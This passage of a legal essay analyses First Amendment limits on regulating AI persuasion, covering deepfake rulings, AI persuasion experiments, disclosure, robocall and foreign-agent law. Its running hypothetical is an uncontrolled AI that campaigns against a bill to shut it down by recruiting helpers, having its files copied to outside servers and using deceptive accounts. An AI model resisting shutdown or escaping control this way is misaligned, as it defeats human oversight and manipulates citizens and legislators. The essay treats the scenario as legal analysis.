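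The First Amendment protects some lies. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely claimed at a public meeting to hold the Medal of Honor, which was a crime under a federal statute. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the statute by six votes to three. Four justices applied strict scrutiny and suggested that the government could publish a database of medal winners instead. Justices Breyer and Kagan applied a looser test but agreed that a narrower law could have achieved the government's aim. Under both opinions, the government may still punish falsehoods that do specific harm, such as perjury and fraud.

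So Congress could not make it a crime for an AI to say something false about the shutdown bill unless the falsehood also caused a kind of harm the law already recognizes. Many of an AI's best arguments would also be opinions or predictions, such as a claim that the shutdown would lead to deaths, and nobody can show that those are false when the AI makes them.

### How election deepfake laws have fared

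Election deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images of candidates, ought to be easier to regulate than honest argument because they work by deceiving people. More than 30 states had passed laws on AI-generated media in political advertising as of June 2026, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley. Most of these laws require a label. Some prohibit realistic impersonations meant to deceive voters, and others let people sue over the use of their likeness.

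California's AB 2839 covered AI-made or altered media that looked authentic and was "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or prospects, or to undermine confidence in an election. Almost anyone who received such material could sue. Christopher Kohls, who had posted a video in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice said things she never said, challenged the law together with the satirical website The Babylon Bee and another online humorist. A federal judge ruled for them in *Kohls v. Bonta* in August 2025. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) found viewpoint discrimination because the law punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that flattered one. It rejected the state's comparison with defamation and fraud because a plaintiff under AB 2839 did not have to show that anyone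 had relied on the fake or been harmed by it.

The judge accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections. The state had real examples, including robocalls that imitated President Biden and told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the 2024 primary. But the law failed because the state had not shown that milder measures, such as fact-checking and suits under existing defamation law, would be inadequate. The judge also found the law too vague; at the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether the Harris video was illegal.

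The same judge blocked a companion law that required platforms to remove election deepfakes, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* reports. That ruling rested on Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

The Babylon Bee also won on similar grounds against Hawaii in January 2026. The state's Act 191 applied from February of each election year until the general election and carried criminal penalties. It banned distributing deceptive media in reckless disregard of the *risk* of harming a candidate or changing how people vote. Judge Shanlyn Park's ruling, quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), held that a speculative risk did not bring the law within the exceptions for defamation and fraud. She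 also held that a standard based on guesses about risk encouraged officials to target views they disliked.

In the Hawaii case, the state's expert called deepfakes sticky and said they spread too fast for corrections to catch up. The expert for The Babylon Bee replied that the same is true of written misinformation, and that crowd-sourced fact-checks slow the spread of false claims. Hawaii's expert agreed that voters with better media skills are less likely to believe a deepfake, but objected mainly that teaching those skills would cost more than a ban. Judge Park responded by citing the Supreme Court's rule that a state may not "sacrifice speech for efficiency".

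The judges who struck down the California and Hawaii laws objected that the laws relied on speculative harm and that the states had not tried other measures first. A better exemption for satire would not have fixed either problem. The Wiley guide attributes the rulings to the lack of a satire exemption, but California's AB 2839 did exempt labeled satire.

Montana lost in court in September 2026, in a case about altered photos rather than realistic video of a speech. A political committee had added pride flags and preferred pronouns to photos of candidates in its flyers, and three of the candidates filed complaints. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, the judge found that protecting elections was a compelling interest, but that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored. The order protects only the committee and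 its treasurer, so the state may still enforce the law against others.

Minnesota still has its election deepfake law, for reasons that have little to do with free speech. The law makes it a crime to share a deepfake in the run-up to an election if the person knows it is fake and intends to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Kohls sued there too, along with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted his Harris video without its parody label. The Eighth Circuit left the law in force in *Kohls v. Ellison* (2026). It agreed that Kohls lacked standing, meaning that the law did not threaten him enough to let him sue, because a video labeled as parody is not a deepfake under the statute. Franson had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, and Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) quotes the court's view that this delay undercut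 her claim of urgency.

Elon Musk's company X has also sued over the same law. In December 2025 a judge dismissed its Section 230 claim, but MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that the ruling did not address the First Amendment. The state has since asked the court to dismiss X's amended complaint, arguing that X faces no credible threat of prosecution. Judges in California, Hawaii and Montana did decide the free-speech question, and those states lost.

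### A ban on the tool

Minnesota has also tried to regulate the software that makes fake images. A law signed in May 2026 bars websites, software developers and others from letting users "nudify" people, that is, create realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original photo does not. Penalties run up to $500,000, and victims can sue. Only one legislator voted against the law. Musk's AI company, xAI, sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, calling the law an "overbroad, content-based ban" on speech and on "the tools of visual expression", CBS News reported.

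Judge Donovan Frank refused on September 4 to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban, without deciding the First Amendment question. In *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office quotes his reasoning that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would not have waited nearly three months to sue. MPR News reports in *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) that the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold on October 2 while xAI appeals. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, so it is weak evidence about how the court will finally rule.

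An interviewee on MPR News (2026) thought Minnesota had a stronger case than California did, because California's law reached political speech. A ban on persuasive AI would be harder still to defend. A nudified image harms an identifiable person who never agreed to it, and a developer can describe the forbidden output precisely enough to build a filter. Nobody can define persuasive outputs as precisely, and any system that writes good prose can produce them. If xAI wins its appeal, a ban on persuasive models would be unlikely to survive in court. If Minnesota wins, the ruling will probably rest on the victims' interests, so it would do little to support restricting a model that argues about politics.

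### Proof that the speech does harm

Even a carefully drafted law needs evidence. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California defended a ban on selling violent video games to minors by citing psychological studies that linked such games to aggression. Justice Scalia's majority opinion required the state to identify an "actual problem" and show that restricting speech was necessary to solve it. California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link and asked the Court to defer to the legislature's prediction. The Court refused because that deference applies under intermediate scrutiny, and this law faced strict scrutiny.

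The studies California relied on mostly showed correlation, and the effects they found were small. In one, children who had just played a violent video game were more likely to complete "explo_e" with a "d" than with an "r". The state's own expert had found effects of about the same size from Bugs Bunny cartoons, which California was not trying to restrict. The state also argued that video games were different because the player takes part in the violence. Scalia answered that interactivity was not new, since readers had been choosing the endings of adventure books for decades. A legislature that wants to treat conversation with an AI as more dangerous than a pamphlet will have to overcome the same objection.

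Research on AI persuasion provides much stronger evidence of causation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) reports three randomized experiments with almost 77,000 participants in the United Kingdom. People chatted with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues, and then rated their agreement on a 100-point scale. A typical persuasive conversation moved them by about 9 points compared with a control group. The most persuasive setup moved them by about 16 points, and by about 26 among those who had disagreed at the start. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. Conversations were roughly 40% to 50% more persuasive than short messages written by the model.

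Training and prompting had the most effect on how persuasive a model was. Further training for persuasion raised a model's effect by as much as 51%, and telling it to pack its answers with facts and evidence raised the effect by 27%. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a percentage point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Two later papers bear on comparisons that matter under *Brown*. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) finds that AI systems persuade better than skilled humans, which answers the objection that a chatbot is no different from a human canvasser. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) finds that AI influences what people do as well as how they answer surveys.

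A court would probably accept from these studies that AI conversation changes opinions, but that doesn't establish a harm. The studies measured whether people agreed with an argument they had just heard, which the First Amendment exists partly to protect. The legislature in *Brown* at least claimed to be preventing violence. To satisfy *Brown*, a government would need to link the change of opinion to something it may lawfully prevent, such as fraud, sabotage or the seizure of power by a system nobody controls, and the experiments did not test for any of these.

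It is also unclear how far the effects carry over to real campaigns. Participants in the 2025 experiments read what the model wrote as part of a study, whereas most people can close a chat window. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a 2025 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay doubt that generative AI will have large effects on elections. They argue that mass persuasion is hard because voters have settled loyalties and give politics limited attention, and that more or better content does little if few people see it. *For digital mass persuasion, exposure matters more than persuasiveness*, a December 2025 paper, supports their view.

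Those doubts are well founded for national elections, and a lawyer challenging such a law for AI companies would quote them. They apply less well to the AI that fights its own shutdown, because it controls thousands of accounts it can use to reach people and may need to persuade only a few legislators or one technician. The 40% of the effect that remains a month after a conversation is modest if the goal is to swing an electorate, but the fading doesn't matter if the person it persuaded acted in the first week. However, a law against political argument in general is less necessary when the persuasion is rarer and more targeted.

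### Manipulation as a category of its own

Some legal scholars would avoid this problem by separating manipulation from persuasion. Helen Norton, in her 2021 article *Manipulation and the First Amendment*, describes manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a person's vulnerabilities. She argues that it causes a different harm from coercion or deception, so the law should be able to address it even when every statement is true. She applies this argument mainly to commercial speech. Courts already let governments ban false or misleading advertising, and she would have them treat manipulative commercial speech similarly.

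Cass Sunstein considers influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate, though he grants that the concept has unclear boundaries. His 2025 book, *Manipulation*, argues for a right not to be manipulated. He would begin with egregious cases, such as companies that trick customers into paying for things they never meant to buy.

Critics object that nobody can draw the line between persuasion and manipulation in politics. Campaign ads with swelling music and frightened children, preachers' appeals to guilt, and charities' photographs of starving dogs all do little to help people deliberate. If officials could ban messages that bypass reflection, they would find grounds to ban many of their opponents' messages. The Supreme Court is also reluctant to add new exceptions to free-speech protection. A state must bring persuasive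 evidence of a long tradition of regulating the category, and in *Chiles* the Court refused to combine several narrower traditions into one. That makes a general law against manipulation hard to defend, because the older laws cover only narrower categories such as fraud and undue influence.

Hidden influence is still easier to identify than the failure to engage reflection in Sunstein's definition, and a ban on covert tricks in sales could probably survive under the looser rules for advertising. But a law aimed at covert psychological tricks could miss the most effective method of AI persuasion that researchers have found. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models persuaded best when they supplied many facts and arguments, and personalization added almost nothing. An AI that persuades this way appeals to the reader's capacity to deliberate and does not exploit a private weakness.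 The law would cover false claims among those facts only if it treated falsehood as manipulation, which would raise the problem in *Alvarez* again.

### A model statute under strict scrutiny

Suppose Congress, alarmed by the campaign against the shutdown bill, passes this law: "No AI system may, in conversation with a member of the public, attempt to change that person's position on a bill before Congress, unless the person has asked it to argue the case." The company or person who runs the system pays the penalty. Congress has taken some care to cover both sides, let willing listeners hear the argument, and exempt public posts. The courts have not yet decided whether AI output counts as fully protected speech, but this example assumes that it does.

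A court would first classify the law as content-based, because it applies to only one topic, pending bills. The law also burdens one kind of speaker, and a challenger would argue that Congress chose that speaker because of one AI's messages. If the hearing records show legislators complaining about the arguments against their bill, the judge may well find viewpoint discrimination despite the law's neutral wording. The exceptions to First Amendment protection do not apply, because the law does not require a false statement, a crime or an injury.

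Congress must next show a compelling interest. The court in *Kohls v. Bonta* accepted an interest in protecting voters from confusion and undue influence, and could rely on a real incident, the fake Biden calls. Preventing an uncontrolled AI system from gaining political power would surely count as compelling too, but shielding citizens from arguments they might find convincing would not. The law's sponsors would therefore need evidence of the danger from uncontrolled systems, and the persuasion experiments supply only part of it.

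The law must also serve the interest, and this one does so poorly. It restricts the chatbots of law-abiding companies that no one suspects of a plot, while a runaway AI would ignore it. It also doesn't cover human lobbyists with the same message or AI-written posts, which the campaign could use instead of chats. California's lawyers faced a similar argument when they tried to save only the labeling requirement for satire. The judge replied that a law that singled out jokes while leaving more harmful fakes unlabeled did not really advance the state's interest.

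The law would probably fail the least-restrictive-means test, which requires the government to prove that the alternatives would not work. Showing that a ban is easier is not enough. A challenger would propose public warnings, teaching people how AI campaigns work, a government reply to the AI's arguments, and prosecution of anyone who hacks or steals for the system. The plaintiffs in *Kohls* also offered evidence that X's crowd-sourced Community Notes and the chatbot Grok were already correcting falsehoods at scale. Congress could answer that an AI fact-checker may not be a reliable remedy if AI systems might side with one another. That argument is stronger than California's, but Congress would have to support it with evidence.

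The opt-in would not make the statute constitutional either, because the postcard in *Lamont* was also an opt-in. A user's request in a chat reveals less than a signed postcard to the government, so the burden is lighter but of the same kind.

Finally, a challenger would argue that the law is vague. If a user asks what a bill does, the system lists its drawbacks before its benefits, and the user turns against the bill, it is unclear whether the system "attempted" to change the user's position. A cautious company would refuse to discuss bills at all. In *Kohls* and the Hawaii ruling, the courts treated that kind of uncertainty as a separate reason to strike a law down.

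Congress could save the statute by narrowing it, as the California judge suggested, to demonstrably false statements about when, where and how to vote, or to falsehoods that actually cause voter intimidation. A court would probably uphold that version, but it would have little effect on the campaign against the shutdown bill. Alternatively, Congress could drop the reference to bills and opinions and forbid anyone to let an AI system open accounts or start conversations unless an identifiable person is responsible for the system. That law would stop the campaign whichever side it took on the bill, so a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. Enforcing it would require some way to tell which accounts have a person behind them, and making everyone prove this would burden people who have a right to speak anonymously.

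## Laws against deception, hidden identity and foreign control

Some laws can apply to a persuasion campaign without anyone having to judge its arguments. They cover speakers who lie to get money, hide who or what they are, flood people with messages or work for a foreign power. These laws have generally done better in court than the deepfake laws that failed in California, Hawaii and Montana. But legislators wrote nearly all of them for people, companies or foreign governments, not for AI systems that have escaped their developers' control.

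### Fraud, impersonation and bribery

A lie becomes fraud only if the liar is after money or some other material benefit, as FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* (2025) points out. The federal wire-fraud statute, which covers most schemes that run over the internet, protects only money and property. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the theory that a person commits wire fraud by depriving someone of information they need to make a good business decision. When an AI misleads a voter about a bill, the voter loses similar information but no property.

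An AI account that pretends to belong to a nurse in Ohio, to sound more credible about the shutdown bill, probably commits no fraud. After *Alvarez*, a state would also struggle to punish the lie itself. But if the account asks readers to donate to a nurses' charity that doesn't exist, that is ordinary fraud. Renting servers under a false name might also count as fraud, even if the AI paid every bill, because the Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that a lie told to win a deal can be wire fraud even when the victim loses no money.

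Governments can punish the impersonation of a real person more easily than the invention of a fake one. Federal law makes it a crime to pose as a federal officer and act as one, and a 2024 Federal Trade Commission rule forbids posing as a government agency or a business in commerce. A 2017 case that did not involve chatbots shows the difference. The Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million public comments on repealing its net-neutrality rules, and New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million, many in the names of real people who had never agreed to comment. A 19-year-old college student on the other side of the issue used software to file another 7.7 million under invented names. Three of the marketing firms behind the fake comments paid more than $4 million to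 settle with the state, which accused them of misusing real people's identities. A campaign that uses AI to invent convincing commenters does not need real people's identities.

Bribery and solicitation don't require a lie. It is a crime to offer a legislator something of value in return for a vote, or for the legislator to accept it. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on encouraging illegal immigration by reading it to cover only intentional solicitation or facilitation of specific unlawful acts. The same distinction between general encouragement and intentional solicitation or facilitation would apply to what an AI says to its helpers.

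### Whom to charge

FIRE's *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) argues that existing law already covers fraud committed with AI, because the person who breaks the law is liable, not the tool. This reasoning covers a swindler who clones a grandson's voice, but in the shutdown case no person used the AI to commit fraud. Prosecutors can't indict software, and the developer, who opposed the campaign, lacks the knowledge that fraud requires. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, thinks courts can hold someone liable when a chatbot defames a person, but notes that they may have trouble identifying the speaker and deciding whether the speaker is at fault.

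The AI's human helpers are easier to prosecute. A technician who copies its files to an outside server without permission commits a computer crime no matter who asked for it, and a legislator who sells a vote is probably guilty of bribery even if an AI sent the money. Conspiracy charges are less certain because a conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people. Federal courts have held that a defendant who agrees only with an undercover agent has not conspired with anyone, and a helper whose only partner was an AI would have a similar defense. Two helpers who worked together would not have that defense.

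Prosecutors can lose even when they know who was responsible. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged the January 2024 calls that imitated President Biden's voice. The FCC fined him $6 million, according to *State and Regulatory Agency Approaches to Limiting Deepfakes in Political Advertising* (2025), a law-review note. But when New Hampshire tried him for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, a jury acquitted him on every count.

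### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Governments can also sue the company that built the system, and Florida is testing the limits of such suits. On June 1, 2026, its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports ten claims, including negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and, against the company, fraudulent misrepresentation.

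The claims most relevant to persuasion rely on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. As the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) explains, an act is deceptive under this law if it is likely to mislead a consumer who is behaving reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. An act can meet this test even if the company didn't mean to deceive anyone. The state can collect up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation is willful if the company should have known its conduct was deceptive.

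Florida relies heavily on OpenAI's marketing. It cites assurances to parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, Altman's promotion of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", and an advertising campaign that shows ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm without mentioning that it makes mistakes. Sellers have no First Amendment right to mislead people about their products, so Florida's claims about this marketing rest on familiar legal principles.

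Florida also alleges, more boldly, that ChatGPT's first-person pronouns and emotive language falsely represent that the product has human characteristics. If a court agreed, a state could treat a chatbot's friendly manner as deception by its seller without finding a false claim in any particular conversation. The law would then cover some of what makes people trust a chatbot, but not its supply of facts and arguments, which Hackenburg and colleagues found most persuasive.

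Florida's claims face a larger First Amendment problem when they target ChatGPT's conversations rather than the advertisements. The complaint blames ChatGPT for encouraging suicides and helping gunmen. Lyons considers similar claims in the Garcia case content-based, however the plaintiff labels them, because the alleged harm came entirely from the chatbot's words. He compares them with *Snyder v. Phelps*, in which the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment barred an emotional-distress suit against people who had picketed a military funeral with anti-gay signs. In separate suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

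A federal judge sent Florida's suit back to state court in September 2026 (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On September 28 Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it had more safety measures in place (Kveglis 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). The state also wants third parties to supply the guardrails and wants OpenAI to stop offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). Halting model development goes far beyond correcting an advertisement, and a judge may well doubt that a consumer-protection law allows it. But Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, thinks the suit probably gives other plaintiffs a playbook, whether or not Florida wins.

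Florida's statute would not directly reach the shutdown campaign. It covers only "trade or commerce", and although the definition is broad, an AI that argues against a bill isn't selling or supplying anything. The developer might still be liable if it had told customers that its system could not act outside their control when its own tests had shown otherwise, because that would have misled them about a product. That risk gives companies a reason to test their systems and to be careful about what they promise, but penalizing the developer would not stop an AI that is already running elsewhere.

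### Labels and the duty to admit being a bot

A disclosure law requires a speaker to add a fact to a message but leaves the rest alone. Americans generally have a right not to say what the government wants them to say, but this right is weaker for sellers. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised to women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, and promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for not mentioning that they might owe court costs. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require a business to give purely factual and uncontroversial information about its own services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Some courts also accept purposes other than preventing deception. FIRE mentions a ruling that let federal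 regulators require labels showing which country meat came from.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited this rule. California required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court voted 5–4 not to apply *Zauderer*, because the notice described the state's services rather than the centers' own and because abortion is a controversial topic. California also required unlicensed centers to say that they were unlicensed. Although this was a plain fact about their own business, the Court rejected the requirement because the state had shown only a hypothetical problem and the burden was heavy. A billboard that said "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages.

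A law requiring chatbots to tell users they are chatbots would have a good chance of being upheld under both cases, because the disclosure is short, true and about the company's own service. The risk of confusion is also real. Florida's complaint cites a 2025 experiment in which people chatted with both a person and an OpenAI model, and picked the model as the human more often than they picked the person.

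In *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that chatbots have far weaker First Amendment protection than social media because they respond to one user at a time and are not a public square. On this view, legislatures can safely impose transparency rules. Lyons thinks many AI outputs are protected speech, but he too expects courts to review many disclosure mandates under intermediate scrutiny. FIRE objects that blanket warning requirements cover many ordinary conversations where nobody needs a warning. This is a fair objection to a badly drafted law, but a legislature could meet it by requiring the warning only where a reasonable person might believe they were talking to a human.

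Labels on content people make with AI are harder to defend. A person who posts a political video isn't selling anything, so *Zauderer* doesn't apply, and FIRE argues that no other exception would allow a general labeling duty either. Its example is a Washington bill that would have required AI providers to embed a hidden, machine-readable mark in every image, video and audio clip their systems made, regardless of subject or whether it could mislead anyone. FIRE also argues that labels can make honest users look deceptive, and that people may trust unlabeled fakes more once they expect fakes to be labeled. An AI system running a covert campaign would be among the least likely to comply with a labeling rule.

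The law-review note, by contrast, defends labeling requirements for realistic deepfakes in political ads, arguing that a label compels only a fact and that states can write the duty as a content-neutral rule about the manner of speech. Courts have not been persuaded so far. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, the court struck down California's disclosure requirement along with its ban. The note also shows how narrow drafting leaves gaps. Michigan's labeling rule covers only the 90 days before an election, so it would have missed an AI-generated picture of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci that Ron DeSantis shared in June 2023.

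Even if courts uphold a requirement to label AI-written messages, the labels may not weaken their arguments. In a 2025 experiment with about 1,600 Americans, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues found that telling readers a policy message came from an AI did not make it less persuasive. A label could still help in the shutdown case, because a senator's aide who reads 5,000 letters from worried voters would want to know that one machine wrote them all, however good the arguments are.

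Since 2019, California has forbidden using a bot to mislead a person about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. The operator can comply by disclosing that it is a bot. The law does not cover votes in a legislature, so the campaign against the shutdown bill would fall outside it. A broader version might survive a First Amendment challenge. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell donors how much of the money they raised went to charity, but it added that a state could require fundraisers to say that they were professionals. Requiring a bot to identify itself is similar, because both disclosures concern the speaker's status.

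The strongest objection to requiring bot labels concerns anonymity. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court protected a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A bot label burdens that right only slightly, because it discloses that the speaker is a bot without identifying its owner. The labeling duty is hard to apply in the shutdown case because it falls on the person who uses the bot, and nobody is using this one.

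### Limits on volume: the example of robocalls

A government can also limit how many messages a machine sends, whatever they are about. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bars most artificial or prerecorded voice calls to cell phones unless the recipient has agreed to them. In February 2024, weeks after the fake Biden calls, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. A 2025 Supreme Court decision means trial courts no longer have to follow the FCC's reading, but they probably will, because "artificial voice" plainly describes an AI voice.

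Whether these limits survive depends on whether they treat all messages alike. In 1995 a federal appeals court upheld Minnesota's robocall law against a candidate for governor who wanted to make automated campaign calls. In 2015 another struck down South Carolina's law because it singled out political and commercial calls. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), political consultants argued that the whole federal ban was unconstitutional because Congress had exempted calls that collected government debts. The Supreme Court agreed that the exemption was unlawful but struck down only the exemption, so the consultants still couldn't make their calls.

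A rule barring automated accounts from starting private chats without the other person's consent would resemble the robocall ban. It would apply to every topic, and the government could defend it as a protection against intrusion. A cap on public posts is harder to justify on that ground because nobody has to read them. The government would need another reason, such as stopping one operator from posing as a crowd.

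Robocall law also offers a model for enforcing such a rule against callers who ignore it. A 2019 statute requires phone companies to authenticate the numbers that calls come from, and the FCC can make other carriers block a provider that doesn't cooperate. Lingo Telecom, the company that vouched for the numbers behind the fake Biden calls, agreed to pay $1 million. The government enforces these rules through the companies that carry the calls, by checking where a call came from without listening to it. The system misses many calls, since Americans still receive billions of robocalls a month. It would also be harder to impose on social-media companies, which have speech rights in how they arrange their feeds.

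### TikTok and the control of a channel

Congress went further with TikTok by regulating who could own the app. It was concerned that China could use its power over ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, to collect data on Americans and to secretly adjust what the app showed them. The appeals court accepted both reasons, but the Supreme Court decided the case on data collection alone.

The appeals court's opinion (D.C. Circuit, 2024) is the strongest judicial support for a law against covert manipulation. TikTok said the government was trying to suppress propaganda. The judges answered that the law targeted a foreign adversary's control of the app, not its content, since new owners could show the same mix of videos after a sale. They distinguished *Lamont* on the same ground. They also reasoned that a foreign government that secretly tilts a debate does what the First Amendment forbids American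 officials to do, so stopping it serves free speech.

The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. It relied on the company's actions abroad at China's request, and on a prediction that the company would try to comply if China asked for the same thing in the United States. The D.C. Circuit found the prediction reasonable and thought it striking that TikTok had never squarely denied manipulating content at China's direction.

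The judges also rejected disclosure as a milder remedy, calling covert manipulation "not a type of harm that can be remedied by disclosure". *DC Circuit Says the TikTok Ban Is Censorship, But Upholds It Anyway*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes this passage and objects that disclosure can't remedy government censorship either. The judges' reasoning makes sense for a feed, because viewers can't tell which videos the company has held back. It applies less well to a fake account, where a label would reveal what the account is hiding.

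In its January 2025 opinion, the Supreme Court declined to decide whether the worry about manipulation was content-based. It found that Congress would have passed the law over the data risk alone, noting that the House report dealt overwhelmingly with data and that no legislator seemed to dispute that risk. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result and was glad that the Court had not endorsed the manipulation rationale. "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion,'" he wrote, since editors of all kinds make choices they don't explain. He was also the only justice to write that he had serious doubts that the law was content-neutral. A legislature that defends a law as a way to prevent covert manipulation therefore has support from one appeals court but no ruling on the question from the Supreme Court.

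The law took effect on January 19, 2025, and TikTok went offline in the US for part of a day. The courts had upheld the law, but President Trump, who took office on January 20, told the Justice Department not to enforce it and renewed that order several times. The change of ownership Congress wanted came a year late, in January 2026, when TikTok's US business passed to a joint venture. ByteDance kept just under 20%, and the main investors included the software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX.

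The manipulation theory would fit the shutdown campaign best if the AI had gained influence over a platform's recommendation system and was secretly demoting posts that supported the bill. It fits openly posted arguments less well, because people can see and answer them. The data theory might also apply, since an AI that talks privately with thousands of people learns a great deal about them. However, the Supreme Court's ruling was narrow, and both theories depended on the involvement of a foreign government that Congress had named as an adversary.

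### Foreign money and foreign agents

Election law gives the government its clearest power to keep foreigners out of politics. *Bluman v. FEC* involved two people in the country on temporary work visas, neither of whom was accused of plotting anything. Benjamin Bluman, a Canadian lawyer in New York, wanted to give money to three candidates and to print flyers for President Obama and hand them out in Central Park. Asenath Steiman, a medical resident, wanted to support Republicans. Federal law barred them from doing any of this.

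In *Bluman v. Federal Election Commission*, Kavanaugh (2011), then an appeals judge sitting on a special three-judge court, assumed that strict scrutiny applied and upheld the ban anyway. Because the government may bar foreign citizens from voting, serving on juries and working as police officers, he concluded that it has a compelling interest in keeping them out of the "activities of American democratic self-government" more generally. He considered spending money to influence voters at least as close to self-government as working as a probation officer, a job the Supreme Court had already let states reserve for citizens. The Supreme Court affirmed without a full opinion on January 9, 2012, according to the FEC, which enforces the ban.

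On its face, Kavanaugh's principle easily covers AI systems. Bluman lived in New York under the laws he wanted to influence. If Congress may still stop him from handing out flyers he has paid for, it could presumably stop a software system that has never been a member of any political community. But the statute applies only to foreign nationals, and a system built in California isn't one, so Congress would have to extend the statute to cover it.

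The ban also has a large gap, because Kavanaugh read the statute to leave foreigners free to engage in issue advocacy, meaning speech that doesn't urge people to vote for or against a particular candidate. Martin (2026), in *Regulating Foreign Political Advocacy*, points out that foreign nationals, including foreign governments, can therefore anonymously spend unlimited sums on political messages in the United States. An AI campaign against a bill is issue advocacy. Even if Congress extended the ban to AI systems, an AI system could still urge people to call their senators, and would break the law only if it told them to vote out the bill's sponsors.

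States have begun to close part of the gap. In 2024 a federal appeals court let Ohio enforce a ban on foreign spending in ballot-measure campaigns, where voters decide an issue directly. *Bluman* did not decide whether a ban could also cover foreign spending to influence a bill in Congress, which is further removed from a public vote.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political work in the United States at the direction or request of a foreign principal, such as a foreign government, to register with the Justice Department and label the material they distribute. Congress passed it in 1938 in response to Nazi propaganda. The Supreme Court upheld an earlier version of the labeling rules in *Meese v. Keene* (1987). Barry Keene, a California state senator, wanted to show three Canadian films about nuclear war and acid rain, but feared for his reputation because the law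 classed them as "political propaganda". The Court ruled against him because he could still show the films and explain the label however he liked. Enforcement weakened in February 2025, when the attorney general limited criminal charges under the act to conduct resembling traditional espionage.

The people an AI recruits do much of what the act describes, since they carry out political work at someone else's request. They would not have to register today, because the AI is not a foreign government, party, company or person. Congress could write a similar duty for anyone who lobbies on an AI system's instructions. *United States v. Harriss* (1954) would help defend it, because the Supreme Court upheld a law there that made paid lobbyists register so that members of Congress would know who was putting pressure on them. Such a duty might be quite effective in the shutdown case. Even if the AI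 ignored the law, its helpers would still be subject to it, and some might reconsider if they had to sign a public form naming the system they were working for.

### An AI that nobody controls

The AI in the shutdown case breaks the rules against fraud when it raises money on false pretenses or steals a real person's identity, but it can run most of its campaign without doing either. It more closely resembles a foreign speaker, because it is outside the political community and, like a foreign organization abroad, almost certainly has no speech rights of its own. However, the foreign-control rules depend on there being a principal behind the speaker, such as a hostile state or an owner who can be made to sell, and this AI has none.

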